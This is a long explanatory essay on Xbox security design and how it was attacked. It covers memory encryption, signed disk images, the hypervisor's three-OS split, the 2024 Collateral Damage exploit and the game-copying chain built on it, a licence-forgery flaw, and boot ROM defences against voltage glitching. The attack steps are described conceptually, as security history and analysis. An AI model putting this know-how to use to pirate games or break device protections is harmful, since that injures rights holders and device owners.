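Integrity means the chip can detect whether someone has changed the data. Encryption alone doesn't provide this. Suppose a program stores 0 in memory when the player hasn't paid for a game, and accepts any other number as proof of payment. An owner who can't read the encrypted value can still flip some of its bits. The chip then decrypts it to a random number, which is almost certainly not 0, and the game starts. Scrambling the program's instructions this way would usually just crash the program, because the owner can't choose what they turn into.

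Freshness means that the chip gets back the latest data it wrote, not an older copy. Suppose a trial version of a game allows 60 minutes of play and keeps the remaining time in memory. The owner records the encrypted counter at the start and puts it back an hour later. The console encrypted that value itself, for that address, so it decrypts correctly. If the console stores a checksum next to the counter, the owner can record and restore that too. In his slides, Gueron counts freshness as part of integrity, by requiring that the processor read back the data "most recently written". Other engineers use "integrity" more narrowly, so a product described as protecting integrity may not stop such replays.

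The Xbox 360 had memory that was encrypted but had no checksums, and icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* explains how this memory was attacked. The encryption depended on a key that changed at every start, the memory address, and a number that changed each time the console reused a stretch of memory. Ciphertext from another address or an earlier session was therefore useless. But the changing number was only 10 bits long, so it had just 1,024 possible values, and old ciphertext could become valid again within a session. The blog's author used this to replace some of the console's code with his own.

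Microsoft seems to have expected tampering there, because the hypervisor almost never read data back from that memory. It relied on a separate, better protected area, and icode4.coffee lists 64 kilobytes of memory on the processor that helped with integrity checks. The Xbox 360 also left some data unencrypted, because the graphics processor and other devices could not decrypt it.

### Encryption at full speed

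According to 3mdeb, the streaming crypto processor on the Xbox One's main chip decrypts the encrypted game data that arrives from the drive, and the chip encrypts it again under a different key before storing it in DRAM. When the processor needs an instruction or a picture, the chip fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it, so the unencrypted game never appears on the circuit board.

Many consoles have to share a game's key, but only the console itself needs to read its DRAM. A designer can therefore give each console a new memory key every time it starts, as Microsoft did on the Xbox 360. 3mdeb's notes don't explain how the Xbox One chooses its memory key, but an owner who obtained a game's key still couldn't use it to read the DRAM or prepare false data for it.

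All this has to happen as fast as the data moves, or the console would slow down. *Xbox Series X System Architecture* (Andrews and Grossman, 2020) reports that the newer console's DRAM can move 560 gigabytes per second. For data from the solid-state drive, the chip has four encryption circuits and four hashing circuits, and each group of four handles more than 5 gigabytes per second in total. Together with the circuits that decompress game files, they do work that would otherwise occupy more than two of the console's eight processor cores while a game loads data at full speed.

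Software couldn't do the same for DRAM, because the traffic is about a hundred times heavier. It would also need decryption instructions that would themselves be in encrypted memory. The hardware therefore has to encrypt and decrypt without involving the program.

Huang objected to encrypting a bus mainly because of the power it would use. The bus he tapped was active less than 10% of the time, whereas good encryption would keep its wires switching almost constantly and raise the power needed to drive it more than tenfold. With some ciphers, a single wrong bit could also corrupt everything that followed until the two ends resynchronized. Memory encryption avoids much of this because it encrypts only the data the chip stores, in small blocks, and adds no traffic when the bus is idle.

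Forrest Norrod, an AMD executive, says in CRN's *AMD's Xbox, PlayStation Work Led To A Big Security Feature In EPYC* that the consoles' memory protection could not slow down games at all. AMD later developed it into the memory encryption of its server processors. Norrod called the consoles' protection one of the main reasons nobody had hacked them. He was promoting the server feature at the time, and had joined AMD only in 2014, after the Xbox One went on sale. The Bliss attack has since broken the 2013 model's security, but it targeted the boot ROM rather than the memory encryption.

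### The XVD container

Most data on a disk doesn't change between updates, so Microsoft can check it more thoroughly than DRAM. Xbox One Research's *Xbox Virtual Drive* describes XVD, the format the console uses for its system images. Games use a slightly modified version called XVC. An XVD file starts with a signed header and a hash tree, followed by a complete, encrypted file system of the same type as a Windows drive.

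The hash tree lets the console check one part of a file without reading the rest. Microsoft divides the encrypted data into blocks and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into new blocks and hashes these in turn, until all the hashes fit into a single block. The hash of that last block goes into the header, and Microsoft signs the hash of the header. Most hashes in the tree are 24 bytes long. If we assume blocks of 4,096 bytes, 170 hashes fit into each, so each level of the tree has about 1/170 as many blocks as the level below it.

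| Level | Blocks in a 90 MB system image | Blocks in a 50 GB game |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 21,973 | 12,207,032 |
| First level of hashes | 130 | 71,807 |
| Second level | 1 | 423 |
| Third level | – | 3 |
| Fourth level | – | 1 |

To check a block of the game, the console hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the first level. It then checks the block containing that entry against the second level, and so on up to the signed header. This uses four blocks of hashes, many of which the console will already have checked for earlier data. If the whole file had a single hash, the console would have to read all 50 gigabytes before it could verify any of them, which would take more than eight minutes on a hard drive that reads 100 megabytes per second.

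Because Microsoft hashes the data in encrypted form, the console can reject an altered block without decrypting it. The cipher, AES-XTS, is common in disk encryption. Its output depends on a block's position, so identical blocks in different places encrypt differently, and an owner can't usefully swap blocks. AES-XTS doesn't detect changes by itself, which is why the format also needs the hash tree.

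These files are better protected against tampering than against being read. The header of a system image contains the content key in encrypted form, and the wiki's contributors think all retail consoles use the same key to decrypt it. If so, anyone who extracted that shared key could read every such image, but still couldn't sign an altered one. For a game, the console gets the content key from Xbox Live or the disc, apparently under another layer of encryption.

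The signature is also why Microsoft replaces system images as a whole. Changing a single file in an image changes the hash of its block, every hash above it, and the header. The console can't sign the new header, so neither it nor an attacker who controls it can edit the system software, and a restart brings back the signed version. In contrast, the XVC format allows games to be updated in chunks.

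The container can't prevent an owner from loading an old image on its own, so the eFuse counter and the version-dependent keys are needed to reject it. But if the header is current, the hash tree does prevent an owner from putting a single old block into a new image, because the block's hash won't match.

Microsoft can't sign data that the console writes itself, such as a saved game, every time it changes. Programs that read this data therefore have to handle errors that someone has put there deliberately, and they sometimes fail. The Xbox 360 attack described by icode4.coffee was meant to start with a bug in how a skateboarding game read its saved games.

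### How much of this applies to DRAM?

The most detailed description of Microsoft's approach to DRAM is a patent application from September 2013, less than two months before the Xbox One went on sale. In *Flexible Memory Addressing For Data Security*, Sell, Chen and Paternoster (2015) propose giving the same physical memory several sets of addresses, each with its own encryption key. Tony Chen, one of the inventors, led the development of the console's security. The application mentions a multimedia console as an example, but it doesn't prove what Microsoft built.

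Suppose the first digit of an address selects the key and the other digits select the place in DRAM. Addresses 3-2750 and 5-2750 then refer to the same memory cells. If a game writes to 3-2750, the memory controller encrypts the data with key 3. If an app then reads 5-2750, the controller decrypts the data with key 5, and the app gets gibberish. Norrod's statement that the consoles had 16 keys fits this scheme, since four bits of the address would be enough to choose among them.

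Sell and colleagues add integrity checks to one or more of these sets of addresses. When the processor writes to a checked set, the controller calculates a hash for each page, a fixed-size piece of memory, and stores it in a table. When the processor reads the data, the controller recalculates the hash and compares the two. Sell and colleagues suggest using the checked sets for data at higher risk.

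Microsoft's later slides are much shorter. For the Xbox One X, Weston lists memory encryption and an "integrity check capability" but doesn't give the extent of either. For the Series X, Andrews and Grossman write "full BW crypto, integrity check regions" (BW means bandwidth).

| Console | Confidentiality of DRAM | Integrity of DRAM | Freshness of DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, 2013 | Encryption of games, with 16 keys | Patent application describes checks for selected areas | Not established |
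| Xbox One X, 2017 | Encryption, extent not stated | A "capability", extent not stated | Not mentioned |
| Series X, 2020 | Encryption at full memory speed | Checks for certain regions | Not mentioned |

The Series X slides are the best evidence of how much memory is protected. They show that encryption runs at the memory's "full bandwidth", but that is a speed and doesn't prove that the console encrypts every byte. The word "regions" strongly suggests that integrity checks cover only part of the memory. None of these sources names the regions or gives their size. The hypervisor would be an obvious candidate for these checks, whereas a few altered bits in a game's graphics would do Microsoft little harm.

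Limiting the checks to part of memory makes sense because hashes need extra memory and work, while encrypted data takes up no more space than the original. With a 32-byte hash for every 4,096-byte page, a table for the Series X's 16 gigabytes would occupy about 128 megabytes, far too much to keep on the chip. A table for a 100-megabyte region would need only about 800 kilobytes.

The table's location also determines whether the console can detect a replay. If the table sits unprotected in DRAM, an owner can restore an old page along with its old hash, and the two will match. Keeping the table on the chip prevents the owner from restoring the old hash, so the check fails. Small regions would therefore make it practical to detect replays of the most important code and data, but Microsoft doesn't claim in its slides that either console does this.

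### Software on the chip sees everything decrypted

AMD places the encryption hardware of its server processors in the memory controllers, on the same piece of silicon as the processor cores. A program running on those cores doesn't need the key, because an ordinary read from its own memory returns decrypted data. This kind of hardware can therefore protect games without any change to their code, but an attacker who takes over a game can also read that game's decrypted data.

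Separate keys can keep a compromised app out of another program's memory, but they don't protect the app's own memory. An attacker who reached Host OS could probably read the contents of whatever the console opened, because Host OS seems to do most of the decryption of XVD files itself, according to Emily and colleagues.

Huang warned in 2002 that attackers could exploit buffer overruns no matter how securely a console starts. These bugs let an attacker write past the end of the memory a program has set aside. Encrypting the console's memory doesn't prevent this either, because the processor decrypts the faulty program and runs it as usual.

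## What could an attacker do after breaking an operating system?

Signatures and encryption don't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in an approved program. The Xbox One runs a web browser, video apps and games from many outside companies, and Microsoft couldn't make all of them free of bugs. It divided the console's software into three operating systems so that breaking one would leave the other two intact. In July 2024 two researchers published an exploit for one of the three, and owners' later use of it shows how well the division worked.

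### The three operating systems

Microsoft built all this software from Windows, so a flaw in the Windows kernel can also exist in the Xbox. According to BetaWiki's *Xbox OS*, the versions before November 2015 were based on Windows 8 and the later ones on Windows 10 and 11. The division in the table follows Xbox One Research.

| | What it runs | What it controls | What it depends on others for |
|---|---|---|---|
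| Host OS | Hardware drivers and the virtual machines | The hardware and the encrypted disk images | Keys, from the security processor |
| System OS | The dashboard, apps, and some games sold as apps | Apps, with their files and settings | Starting a game, through Host OS |
| Game OS | One game | That game's files and its scratch space | Controller input and user details, through System OS |

The hypervisor keeps the three apart by controlling which memory each one can address. An ordinary operating system translates a program's addresses into locations in DRAM. The hypervisor adds a second translation, which the operating system can't change. If System OS asks for address 5,000, the hypervisor's table might lead to location 80,000, and no address that System OS can use leads to a game's memory. An attacker who takes over the System OS kernel controls only the first translation.

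Host OS also supervises the other two. When System OS crashes, Host OS saves an encrypted record of the crash and restarts the virtual machine.

The separation can't be complete, because a game needs the controller and the dashboard must be able to start a game. The systems exchange data through shared memory and send each other requests, and an attacker can send requests too. Xbox One Research's *Launching Game OS & Game Executables* describes the request that starts a game, in which System OS sends Host OS the game's name, its identity number, the location of its disk image and about fifteen other items. Host OS starts the virtual machine without verifying any of these, as long as one of the locations leads to a valid disk image.

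The requirement that the image be valid limits what an attacker in System OS can do. A valid image presumably has to carry Microsoft's signature, so the attacker can choose which genuine image to start but can't supply their own. The unchecked details may still matter, because Host OS stores some of them and later passes them to the other systems as a description of the running game. Xbox One Research points out this gap but doesn't describe an attack that uses it.

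### Collateral Damage

Emma Kirkpatrick, who publishes as carrot_c4k3, found a way into the kernel of System OS and wrote the exploit. Lander Brandt wrote the part that then loads further programs. *Collateral Damage*, their release notes, lists both the Xbox One and Xbox Series consoles as targets. Vulners' *Exploit for Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition in Microsoft* (2024) dates the release to 15 July 2024.

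The attack started in Game Script, a Microsoft Store app that lets people write and run small programs. It then used CVE-2024-30088, a flaw in the Windows kernel, to get out of the app and into the kernel. The flaw is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which an app can change a value after the kernel checks it but before the kernel uses it.

Suppose an app calls the kernel to write a result to address 4,000, which is in the app's memory. The kernel checks the address and accepts it. If the app then changes the address to 9,000, which is in the kernel's memory, just before the kernel writes, the kernel overwrites its own data. The app has very little time to make the change, so it may need many attempts. Huang's doctored memory module, Snoop-RAM, would use hardware to exploit the same gap between the check and the write.

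The attacker also has to know where the kernel keeps its data, and Windows loads its kernel at a different address each time it starts. Kirkpatrick and Brandt found the address through a processor side channel, an unintended signal such as a small difference in timing. Both steps can fail, and a failed attempt may crash the console.

The exploit works on three versions of the system software: 10.0.25398.4478, 4908 and 4909. Xbox One Research lists 4910 as the first fixed version but gives no date. That version must have come out before 13 August 2024, when Microsoft released 4911, and probably by 10 June. A reader of the technology site OSnews linked to an article of that date whose web address includes the claim that the latest update had probably fixed the flaw. If so, the fix was available five weeks before the exploit became public, and only owners who had not updated could use the exploit.

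Those owners got a command prompt with SYSTEM privileges, the highest level an ordinary Windows program can have. Kirkpatrick and Brandt presented the first release as a tool for developers. They still listed installing unapproved apps and launching unsigned programs outside the app format as future work.

System OS also kept checking signatures after the break. When the hobbyists at Xbox One Research tried to run PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, the main program started because Microsoft had signed it, but the console blocked the libraries it needed from other companies. Within two weeks of the exploit's release, the group got around this by using another signed Microsoft program, a developer tool that runs source code given to it. A signature shows that Microsoft approved a program, but it doesn't limit what people can make the program do.

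Installing unapproved apps worked on the Xbox One but not on the Series consoles, which reported every such package as modified or corrupted. The group's theory was that the newer consoles no longer accept the shared test key it had used to encrypt the packages.

### How owners copied games

An attacker who controls System OS doesn't get the contents of a game, because the game runs in a different virtual machine. Owners needed a second flaw inside Game OS, and they found one in a commercial game, *Warhammer: Vermintide 2*. The game can run scripts written in Lua, and a doctored saved game could make it run scripts of the owner's choice. As with the skateboarding game on the Xbox 360, the attack used a file that Microsoft can't sign. Xbox One Research released its tools for this attack on 9 July 2024, six days before Collateral Damage.

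The two flaws together were enough to copy games. Every game has a scratch area, an encrypted disk image for temporary files. An owner could use System OS to replace Vermintide 2's scratch area with a complete second game and load the second game's licence. Host OS then opened the second game as if it were temporary data, and a script inside Vermintide 2 could read the decrypted files. A tool for this appeared on 19 July, four days after Collateral Damage.

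This first method worked only on the oldest of the three vulnerable versions. On the next two, Vermintide 2's scratch area was empty. The group thought the most likely reason was that Host OS no longer allowed more than one game to be open for the same virtual machine. They then discovered that a game could request that disk images be opened or closed, without any permission check. Vermintide 2 could close its own image, which surprisingly didn't stop it from running, and open another game's image in its place. Only one game was open at a time, so the new restriction didn't apply. This second method worked on all three versions.

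The console decrypted each game with the right key but gave the result to the wrong program. Nobody extracted a key or broke the encryption of the memory or the disk images. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when it uses rights the attacker lacks to carry out the attacker's request. A commenter on Hacker News recalls the same pattern on the PlayStation 3, where hackers spent years on the hypervisor before finding it much easier to attack the operating system for games, which the hypervisor trusted and would decrypt anything for.

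### Could the copies run on other machines?

People had copied Xbox One games long before 2024. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* records the first copy on 16 November 2013, six days before the console went on sale. But those early copies were probably only duplicates of the encrypted data on a disc or in a download.

The copies from 2024, by contrast, were not encrypted. The best evidence is that one of them ran on a PC, which an encrypted copy could not have done. In the same Hacker News thread, a member of a community devoted to the old console editions of Minecraft says that they used Collateral Damage to copy *Minecraft: Xbox One Edition*. Some of them then reportedly improved WinDurango, software that lets a PC run Xbox One games, until the game worked. The member mentions only Collateral Damage, but Xbox One Research's more technical account shows that the copying also required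 the flaw in Vermintide 2. Somebody later leaked the source code of that Minecraft edition, including a PC version.

There is no documented case of such a copy running on an unmodified retail console, and the design gives good reasons to think that it couldn't. Copying produces loose files, which somebody would have to pack into a new disk image, with a new hash tree and a header signed by Microsoft, before a console would accept them. Owners can also duplicate the original encrypted image, with its signature, but another console won't start it without a licence. The copied games could therefore be played on PCs, as far as WinDurango or similar software could run them, but they didn't give Xbox owners free games to play on their consoles.

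The method also required a licence for each game an owner wanted to copy, so somebody had to obtain the game legitimately first. That limits what one person can gain, but not what a group can, because everyone in the group can use one buyer's copy.

### The licence check that Windows shares

An owner might get round all of this by forging a licence. The console would then run the genuine game as though he had paid for it, so he would not need to decrypt anything. In 2024 two groups found that people could forge Microsoft Store licences on Windows PCs, and Microsoft had largely copied the software involved from the Xbox One.

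A licence is a list of entries, such as the product and the device, followed by an entry with Microsoft's signature over everything before it. Windows checked the signature correctly but also accepted any entries after it without checking them. If one of these had the same type as an earlier entry, Windows used the later one. Somebody with a genuine licence for a free app could therefore add an entry naming a paid app after the signature, and Windows would treat the result as a licence for the paid app.

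WitherOrNot's *Keyhole* describes how members of MASSGRAVE, a group that circumvents Windows licensing, found this flaw and kept it to themselves. They also found a Windows program that contained, in plain view, a working key for signing the outer layer of a licence. The security company Cisco Talos reported the same flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2024, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 August (*Microsoft CLIPSP.SYS License update signature check bypass vulnerability*, 2024). It was one of eight flaws that Talos found in this part of Windows. Laulheret, who discovered them, blames the scrambling that Microsoft had applied to the code to discourage outsiders from studying it. He thinks the scrambling may also have hidden simple mistakes from the people whose job was to find them.

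WitherOrNot and colleagues then saw the same mistake in leaked source code for the Xbox One. But according to a note in the original post, Keyhole doesn't work on the Xbox, because the console reads the data entries and the signature entries separately. OSnews reported the shared code and mistake but left out this note. On the available evidence, the mistake made licences forgeable on Windows but not on the console.

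On a PC, a driver in the Windows kernel verifies licences, so an attacker who controls the kernel can tamper with the driver. On the Xbox One, according to WitherOrNot, the security processor verifies them, and an attacker in System OS doesn't control that processor. WitherOrNot invited owners of exploited consoles to experiment with their licence files but didn't report any results.

Even with Keyhole fixed, store games on a PC are easy to copy. Microsoft's developer documentation warns that a PC user with a valid licence can easily decrypt a game, run it outside the store and share it. It recommends that games with their own servers verify the licence there. When a game was sold for both PC and console, a buyer could decrypt the PC version more easily, so the console's encryption mattered more for games that Microsoft sold only for the console.

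### What had failed before 2026

By the summer of 2024, Microsoft had failed to keep at least some games secret. In the earlier cost formula, the attack needs only one vulnerable console for each game, and each additional player costs almost nothing. The update to version 4910 closed the way into System OS, but the failure is permanent for games already copied because the update couldn't recall those copies. It probably did protect later releases, at least those that won't run on the older versions. Xbox One Research thought its second method might work again on newer software if somebody found another entry point.

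The ban on unsigned code had partly failed. Owners ran their own programs in System OS and their own scripts inside a game, but only on old versions, and they lost control when the console restarted. There is little public record of deeper breaks from this period. A ConsoleMods Wiki entry that appears to predate Collateral Damage reports that a user called Doom ran code in the security processor's boot ROM. Doom is Markus Gaasedelen's nickname, so this was probably an early stage of the work that led to Bliss. The entry doesn't mention whether he went on to control Host OS or the hypervisor. In *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One at the silicon*, Jacobs counts the 2026 demonstration as the first public and reproducible break of the console's hardware defences.

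Another entry in the wiki credits Xbox One Research with a September 2019 method for loading a custom VBI, the file that holds a kernel and hypervisor. The entry isn't good evidence that the method broke retail consoles, because it doesn't specify whether the method worked on them, and development hardware permits much more.

Cheating is the least certain of the three. According to the same wiki, a flaw in the console's file browser let owners take saved games off the console in 2017, edit them and put them back, and another tool edited the copies that Microsoft stores online. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the method was published, and the second tool no longer works. According to its author's later account, an exploit from December 2019 could run code on a console through Xbox Live messages, which puts other players' consoles at risk as well as the attacker's own.

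None of these is a cheat program running in an online match. Collateral Damage wasn't much use for online cheating, because it worked only on outdated versions of the console's operating system and Xbox Live requires the current one. Kirkpatrick and Brandt advised users to block the console's connection to Xbox Live so that it wouldn't update itself.

The outcome might have been different if someone had used the flaw secretly before Microsoft fixed it. Attestation reports hashes of the software that the console started. Collateral Damage takes over a genuine, up-to-date system after that software starts, without changing what was measured, so the hashes would have been correct. The attacker still couldn't have read the game's memory to find hidden opponents, because the hypervisor prevents that. But controller input passes through System OS on its way to the game, and an attacker there might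 have been able to alter it, for example to steady a player's aim. Microsoft might have noticed, because the console sends it a record of nearly everything that happens in normal use. No such cheat is on public record, but anyone who had one would have had good reason to keep it secret.

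## How did the boot ROM defend itself against deliberate faults?

The attacks on the operating systems left the boot ROM untouched. An attacker who finds no mistake in the boot ROM's code can still try to make it run incorrectly by disturbing the chip. Hackers had already broken the Xbox 360 that way, and Microsoft designed the Xbox One's boot ROM assuming they would try again.

The Xbox 360's design made glitching much easier than it needed to be. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* explains that the console's processor had a reset line on the circuit board. A hacker called GliGli found that a very short pulse on this line could make the processor execute some instructions wrongly without restarting it. The pulse had to arrive while the console was comparing a program's hash with the approved one. Another line slowed the processor by a factor of 128, which gave hackers far longer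 to hit the comparison. They knew when it started because the console sent progress codes over eight wires to help engineers diagnose start-up faults. According to Free60's *POST*, Microsoft removed these codes from the bootloaders in a later update and added random delays. It could change the bootloaders because they were stored in rewritable flash. The Xbox One's boot ROM couldn't be rewritten, so its defences had to be ready before the factory made the first chip.

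### How reliable are the reported numbers?

Most of what the public knows about these defences comes from Gaasedelen's talk in March 2026. His abstract at Thinkst lists several but gives no counts. The most detailed counts come from The CyberSec Guru's retelling, but other accounts support its description of the mechanisms better than its numbers.

| Defence | Reported figure | Support elsewhere |
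|---|---|---|
| Random stalls | 37, using about 150,000 of some 300,000 executed instructions | Thinkst, Semiconductor Engineering and mike_hearn mention the stalls but give no number |
| Checkpoints | 13 | mike_hearn describes the running hash but gives no number |
| Protected memory regions | 12 | Semiconductor Engineering and mike_hearn describe the isolation but give no number |
| Executable code | About 19 KB | Semiconductor Engineering and mike_hearn agree |

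mike_hearn adds that Gaasedelen went through some slides too quickly for viewers to read without pausing the recording, so a listener could easily have copied a figure wrongly. The counts of 37, 13 and 12 are therefore best treated as one listener's notes. The arguments below don't depend on their being exact.

### No reset pin and no slow clock

According to The CyberSec Guru, the Xbox One has no reset pin that an attacker can use for glitching, and no way to slow its clock. Owners can still restart the whole console. Torus's *Achieving Bliss Part 1* describes repeating the first part of Gaasedelen's work on a real machine, using a reset line on the circuit board to start again after each attempt. The reset itself doesn't corrupt an instruction.

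Slowing a processor's clock makes a fault easier to time, as hackers found with the Xbox 360. For years they believed that the later Slim models had no line for slowing the processor drastically. They used a method that slowed it only about threefold, and owners often waited several minutes for a successful start. Then someone shared schematics that showed the line. Using it slowed the Slim by a factor of 640, and Positive Labs reports that modified consoles then started instantly. At that factor, a comparison that normally takes 10 nanoseconds takes 6.4 microseconds, so a cheap modchip can hit it much more reliably.

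Microsoft couldn't eliminate the power supply as a means of attack, because the chip needs electricity from outside. But the supply is hard to disrupt, because the voltage regulator counteracts any dip and capacitors near the chip release stored charge to fill it. Even after removing many of the capacitors, Torus could at first lower the 1.2-volt supply only to about 1.0 volts, which wasn't enough to cause a fault.

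Leaving out the reset and clock controls probably cost Microsoft little money. It hurts engineers and repairers most, because they would like to slow down or pause a faulty chip to see where it fails.

### Ports and progress codes switched off

According to Semiconductor Engineering, Microsoft disabled the UART and JTAG interfaces. The UART is a simple serial connection that chips often use to print messages, and JTAG can let an engineer pause a processor and inspect its memory. An attacker could use either one to learn what the boot ROM was doing when a glitch hit.

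The progress codes are still in the boot ROM. Microsoft burned a setting into the eFuses, and the code in 0SP and 1SP reads it to decide whether to send them out. This presumably lets Microsoft use the same chip design in its laboratories, where engineers need the codes, and in the consoles it sells. But a glitch can corrupt the processor's decision, and both Gaasedelen and Torus turned the codes back on that way. Deleting the codes from the ROM would have removed this weakness, but engineers would no longer have been able to use them.

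Attackers also had no official data sheets for the custom chip, but that kind of secrecy rarely lasts as long as a console. Torus found useful points on the circuit board using leaked schematics that had been circulating for at least four or five years.

### Random stalls

A glitch has to arrive at the right moment, so Microsoft varied the boot ROM's timing. The ROM contains loops that do nothing except wait for a random length of time, which makes the same instruction run earlier or later each time the console starts.

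Suppose an attacker fires a glitch at a fixed time after power-on and has to hit an instruction that lasts one clock tick. Without a random stall, the attacker can find the right time by trial and error and then hit the instruction at every start. If the console first waits between one and six ticks, with each delay equally likely, a glitch at any fixed time can hit the instruction in at most one start out of six on average.

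Making a random stall longer lowers an attacker's chances much faster than adding another stall of the same length. If each stall is like the roll of a die and the attacker must guess the total, a second die doesn't help. Six of the 36 combinations give 7, so an attacker who always guesses 7 is still right one time in six. With three dice, the best guesses are 10 and 11, which each come up in 27 of 216 combinations, or one in eight.

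The reported figures allow a rough estimate of the real scale. If 37 stalls use 150,000 instructions, they average about 4,050 each. This estimate assumes that each stall is equally likely to last any number of instructions from 0 to 8,100, and that a glitch affects exactly one instruction. It also assumes that the attacker can restart the console once a second, and that one hit in 100 has the desired effect.

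| Stalls between the attacker's timing signal and the target | Best chance of hitting the target per start | Average wait for success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 | 1 in 8,100 | 9 days |
| 10 | 1 in 19,000 | 22 days |
| 37 | 1 in 36,000 | 41 days |

A real glitch may last long enough to cover several instructions, which would shorten these waits. But they would be longer for an attacker who doesn't already know the best moment to glitch, because finding it takes many more attempts.

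The first stall provides most of the protection against an attacker who counts from power-on. Microsoft used 37 because an attacker can instead count from any signal that always appears just before the target instruction, which makes every stall before that signal irrelevant. Spreading the stalls through the program makes it likely that at least one will fall between any useful signal and the target. Disabling the progress codes complements the stalls, since each code would have given attackers a new place to start counting.

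The stalls cost very little. At 100 million instructions per second, an assumed speed, 150,000 wasted instructions would add 1.5 milliseconds to each start.

### What side channels could still reveal

Even with its official signals switched off, a processor leaks information through its power use, which changes with the work it does. The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen discovered the random stalls by measuring the current. Such leaks, called side channels, can also reveal a cryptographic key if power use or timing depends on the key's bits.

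Before the console went on sale, SemiAccurate's *How well does the XBox One do against sidechannel crypto attacks?* (2013) put that question to specialists, after demonstrations in which the company Cryptography Research extracted keys from smartphones in seconds. It called the answers surprising but published them only for certain paying subscribers, so the public article is little evidence of whether the console resisted such attacks. Gaasedelen's abstract at Thinkst is better evidence. He wrote that the boot ROM offered "only the faintest side channels", which suggests that they leaked very little an attacker could use, but also that Microsoft hadn't eliminated them.

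### Checkpoints with a running hash

An attacker who times a fault correctly may be able to make the processor skip part of the program. To catch this, the boot ROM updates a running hash at each checkpoint. If the processor misses a step or runs the steps out of order, the hash comes out wrong and the system halts and resets.

The toy function from the boot chain adds two numbers, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. Suppose the running value starts at 20, and the checkpoints add 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The value becomes 441, then 837, then 721. If a glitch makes the processor jump from the first checkpoint to the third, it gets 727 instead of 721, and the console resets. mike_hearn points out that the program's own logic makes such a jump impossible. An ordinary programmer would therefore have no reason to check for it.

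If the 13 reported checkpoints are evenly spaced, one runs about every 23,000 executed instructions. If a glitch skips a single instruction between two checkpoints without changing what goes into the hash, the hash is still correct. The checkpoints therefore detect large jumps well, but Microsoft needed another defense against small faults. According to The CyberSec Guru, the checkpoints also check for memory errors.

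The "fault-tolerant software patterns" in Gaasedelen's abstract may have protected against some of the smaller faults. He doesn't list them there, but programmers commonly use two such techniques. One is to repeat an important comparison, so that the attacker has to corrupt it twice during the same boot. The other is to represent "approved" by a long, irregular number instead of 1, because flipping a single bit can turn 0 into 1 but can't turn 0 into the long number.

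These checks add code to a program that Microsoft wanted to keep small. They may also stop a healthy console after a stray electrical fault, but that is a minor problem because the owner only has to switch the console on again.

### Memory jails

Microsoft also prepared for an attacker taking control of part of the boot ROM's program. The security processor's MPU limits which memory a piece of code may read, write or execute. The CyberSec Guru reports that the boot ROM uses the MPU to create 12 regions, and calls the resulting compartments "jails". A small, privileged part of the code sets up the regions, while other parts run with fewer rights, like apps under an operating system.

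The code that reads flash memory needs the MPU's protection most, because an owner can put any data in flash. If a glitch lets an attacker redirect the processor while it is copying that data, the MPU limits the attacker to the memory that the flash-reading code needs. The attacker must then find another way to reach the rest of the security processor's memory.

This protection makes the boot ROM more complicated, because the ROM has to switch between privileged and unprivileged code. The instructions that configure and enable the MPU also run without its protection, and Gaasedelen's attack exploited that gap.

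### Error correction on instructions

A glitch can damage an instruction on its way from the ROM to the processor. Microsoft stored error-correcting bits in the silicon alongside the boot code to detect this damage. Semiconductor Engineering and The CyberSec Guru both mention this protection, but neither specifies which error-correcting code Microsoft used.

The simplest version adds one bit to each instruction so that the total number of ones is always even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd and the chip can detect the damage. Two flips leave the total even, so real designs use more check bits. A common scheme adds seven check bits to every 32 bits of data, which lets the chip correct any one-bit error and detect any two-bit error. Protecting the whole 64 KB boot ROM this way would take another 14 KB of storage on the chip.

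Error correction ensures that the processor receives the right instruction, but not that the processor executes it correctly. If a voltage glitch disturbs the circuits that decode the instruction or calculate its result, the check bits still match. The CyberSec Guru describes the fault that restored the progress codes as a decoding fault, which would explain why error correction didn't stop it.

### A program small enough to review

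All these measures would be pointless if an owner could exploit an ordinary bug in the boot ROM, so Microsoft kept the code to about 19 KB, made it as simple as possible, and had it run straight through once. According to mike_hearn, the company wrote all of it from scratch, although much of this code would normally come from the maker of the processor or its firmware. That must have been more work for Microsoft's engineers, but it meant they knew what every instruction was for.

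mike_hearn and The CyberSec Guru both describe the code as free of bugs. It's safer to say that nobody has reported one, since no amount of review can prove that none exists. But Gaasedelen studied this code closely and still resorted to glitching, which counts in Microsoft's favour.

Keeping the boot ROM's code secret gave less protection than writing it well. mike_hearn writes that the code never leaked, so somebody had to look at the chip through an electron microscope and turn the pattern in the silicon back into bits. This laboratory work is expensive, but only one group has to do it, and only once, so it counts towards the research cost, R. The defences therefore had to work against an attacker who knew exactly what the boot ROM would do next.

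### Voltage monitors

The 2013 model's measures either make a fault harder to time or limit its effect. A voltage monitor can respond to the glitch itself by resetting the processor when the supply voltage drops below a minimum level.

Choosing that level is difficult, because a busy processor draws more current than an idle one and the voltage varies in normal use. A monitor that is too sensitive will restart healthy consoles in the middle of a game, while one that is too tolerant will miss some attacks.

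The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had enabled voltage monitors by the end of 2014. A comment on Hacker News describes the more advanced protection as "not enabled" on early versions of the Xbox One. This suggests that the circuits may already have been in the chip at launch, and that Microsoft switched them on after more testing. The year 2013 may therefore be a misleading guide to which consoles are vulnerable. The One S didn't arrive until August 2016, so an original Xbox One from 2015 may look the same as a launch console but have working monitors.

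The earlier boards also seem to react to abnormal voltages. When Torus lowered the supply to about 0.6 volts, the whole console restarted. Torus suspected that the cause was the spike afterwards, when the voltage rose above its normal level, and guessed that either the voltage regulator or a sensor in the main chip had detected it. Once a small added circuit had reduced the spike, even deeper dips disturbed the security processor without restarting the console. If Torus is right, this protection reacts to voltages that are too high, and an attacker can avoid it by bringing the voltage back up more gently.

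The proper monitors may also have a weakness. According to the Hacker News comment, Gaasedelen speculated that an attacker might be able to glitch the monitors' on-off setting, because software or a fuse can disable them. The progress codes had the same problem. Microsoft could avoid the problem by wiring the monitors permanently on, but then it couldn't switch them off if they caused false alarms. The idea is still a hypothesis, and Gaasedelen has no current plans to test it on newer consoles.

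### Which later defences has anyone tested?

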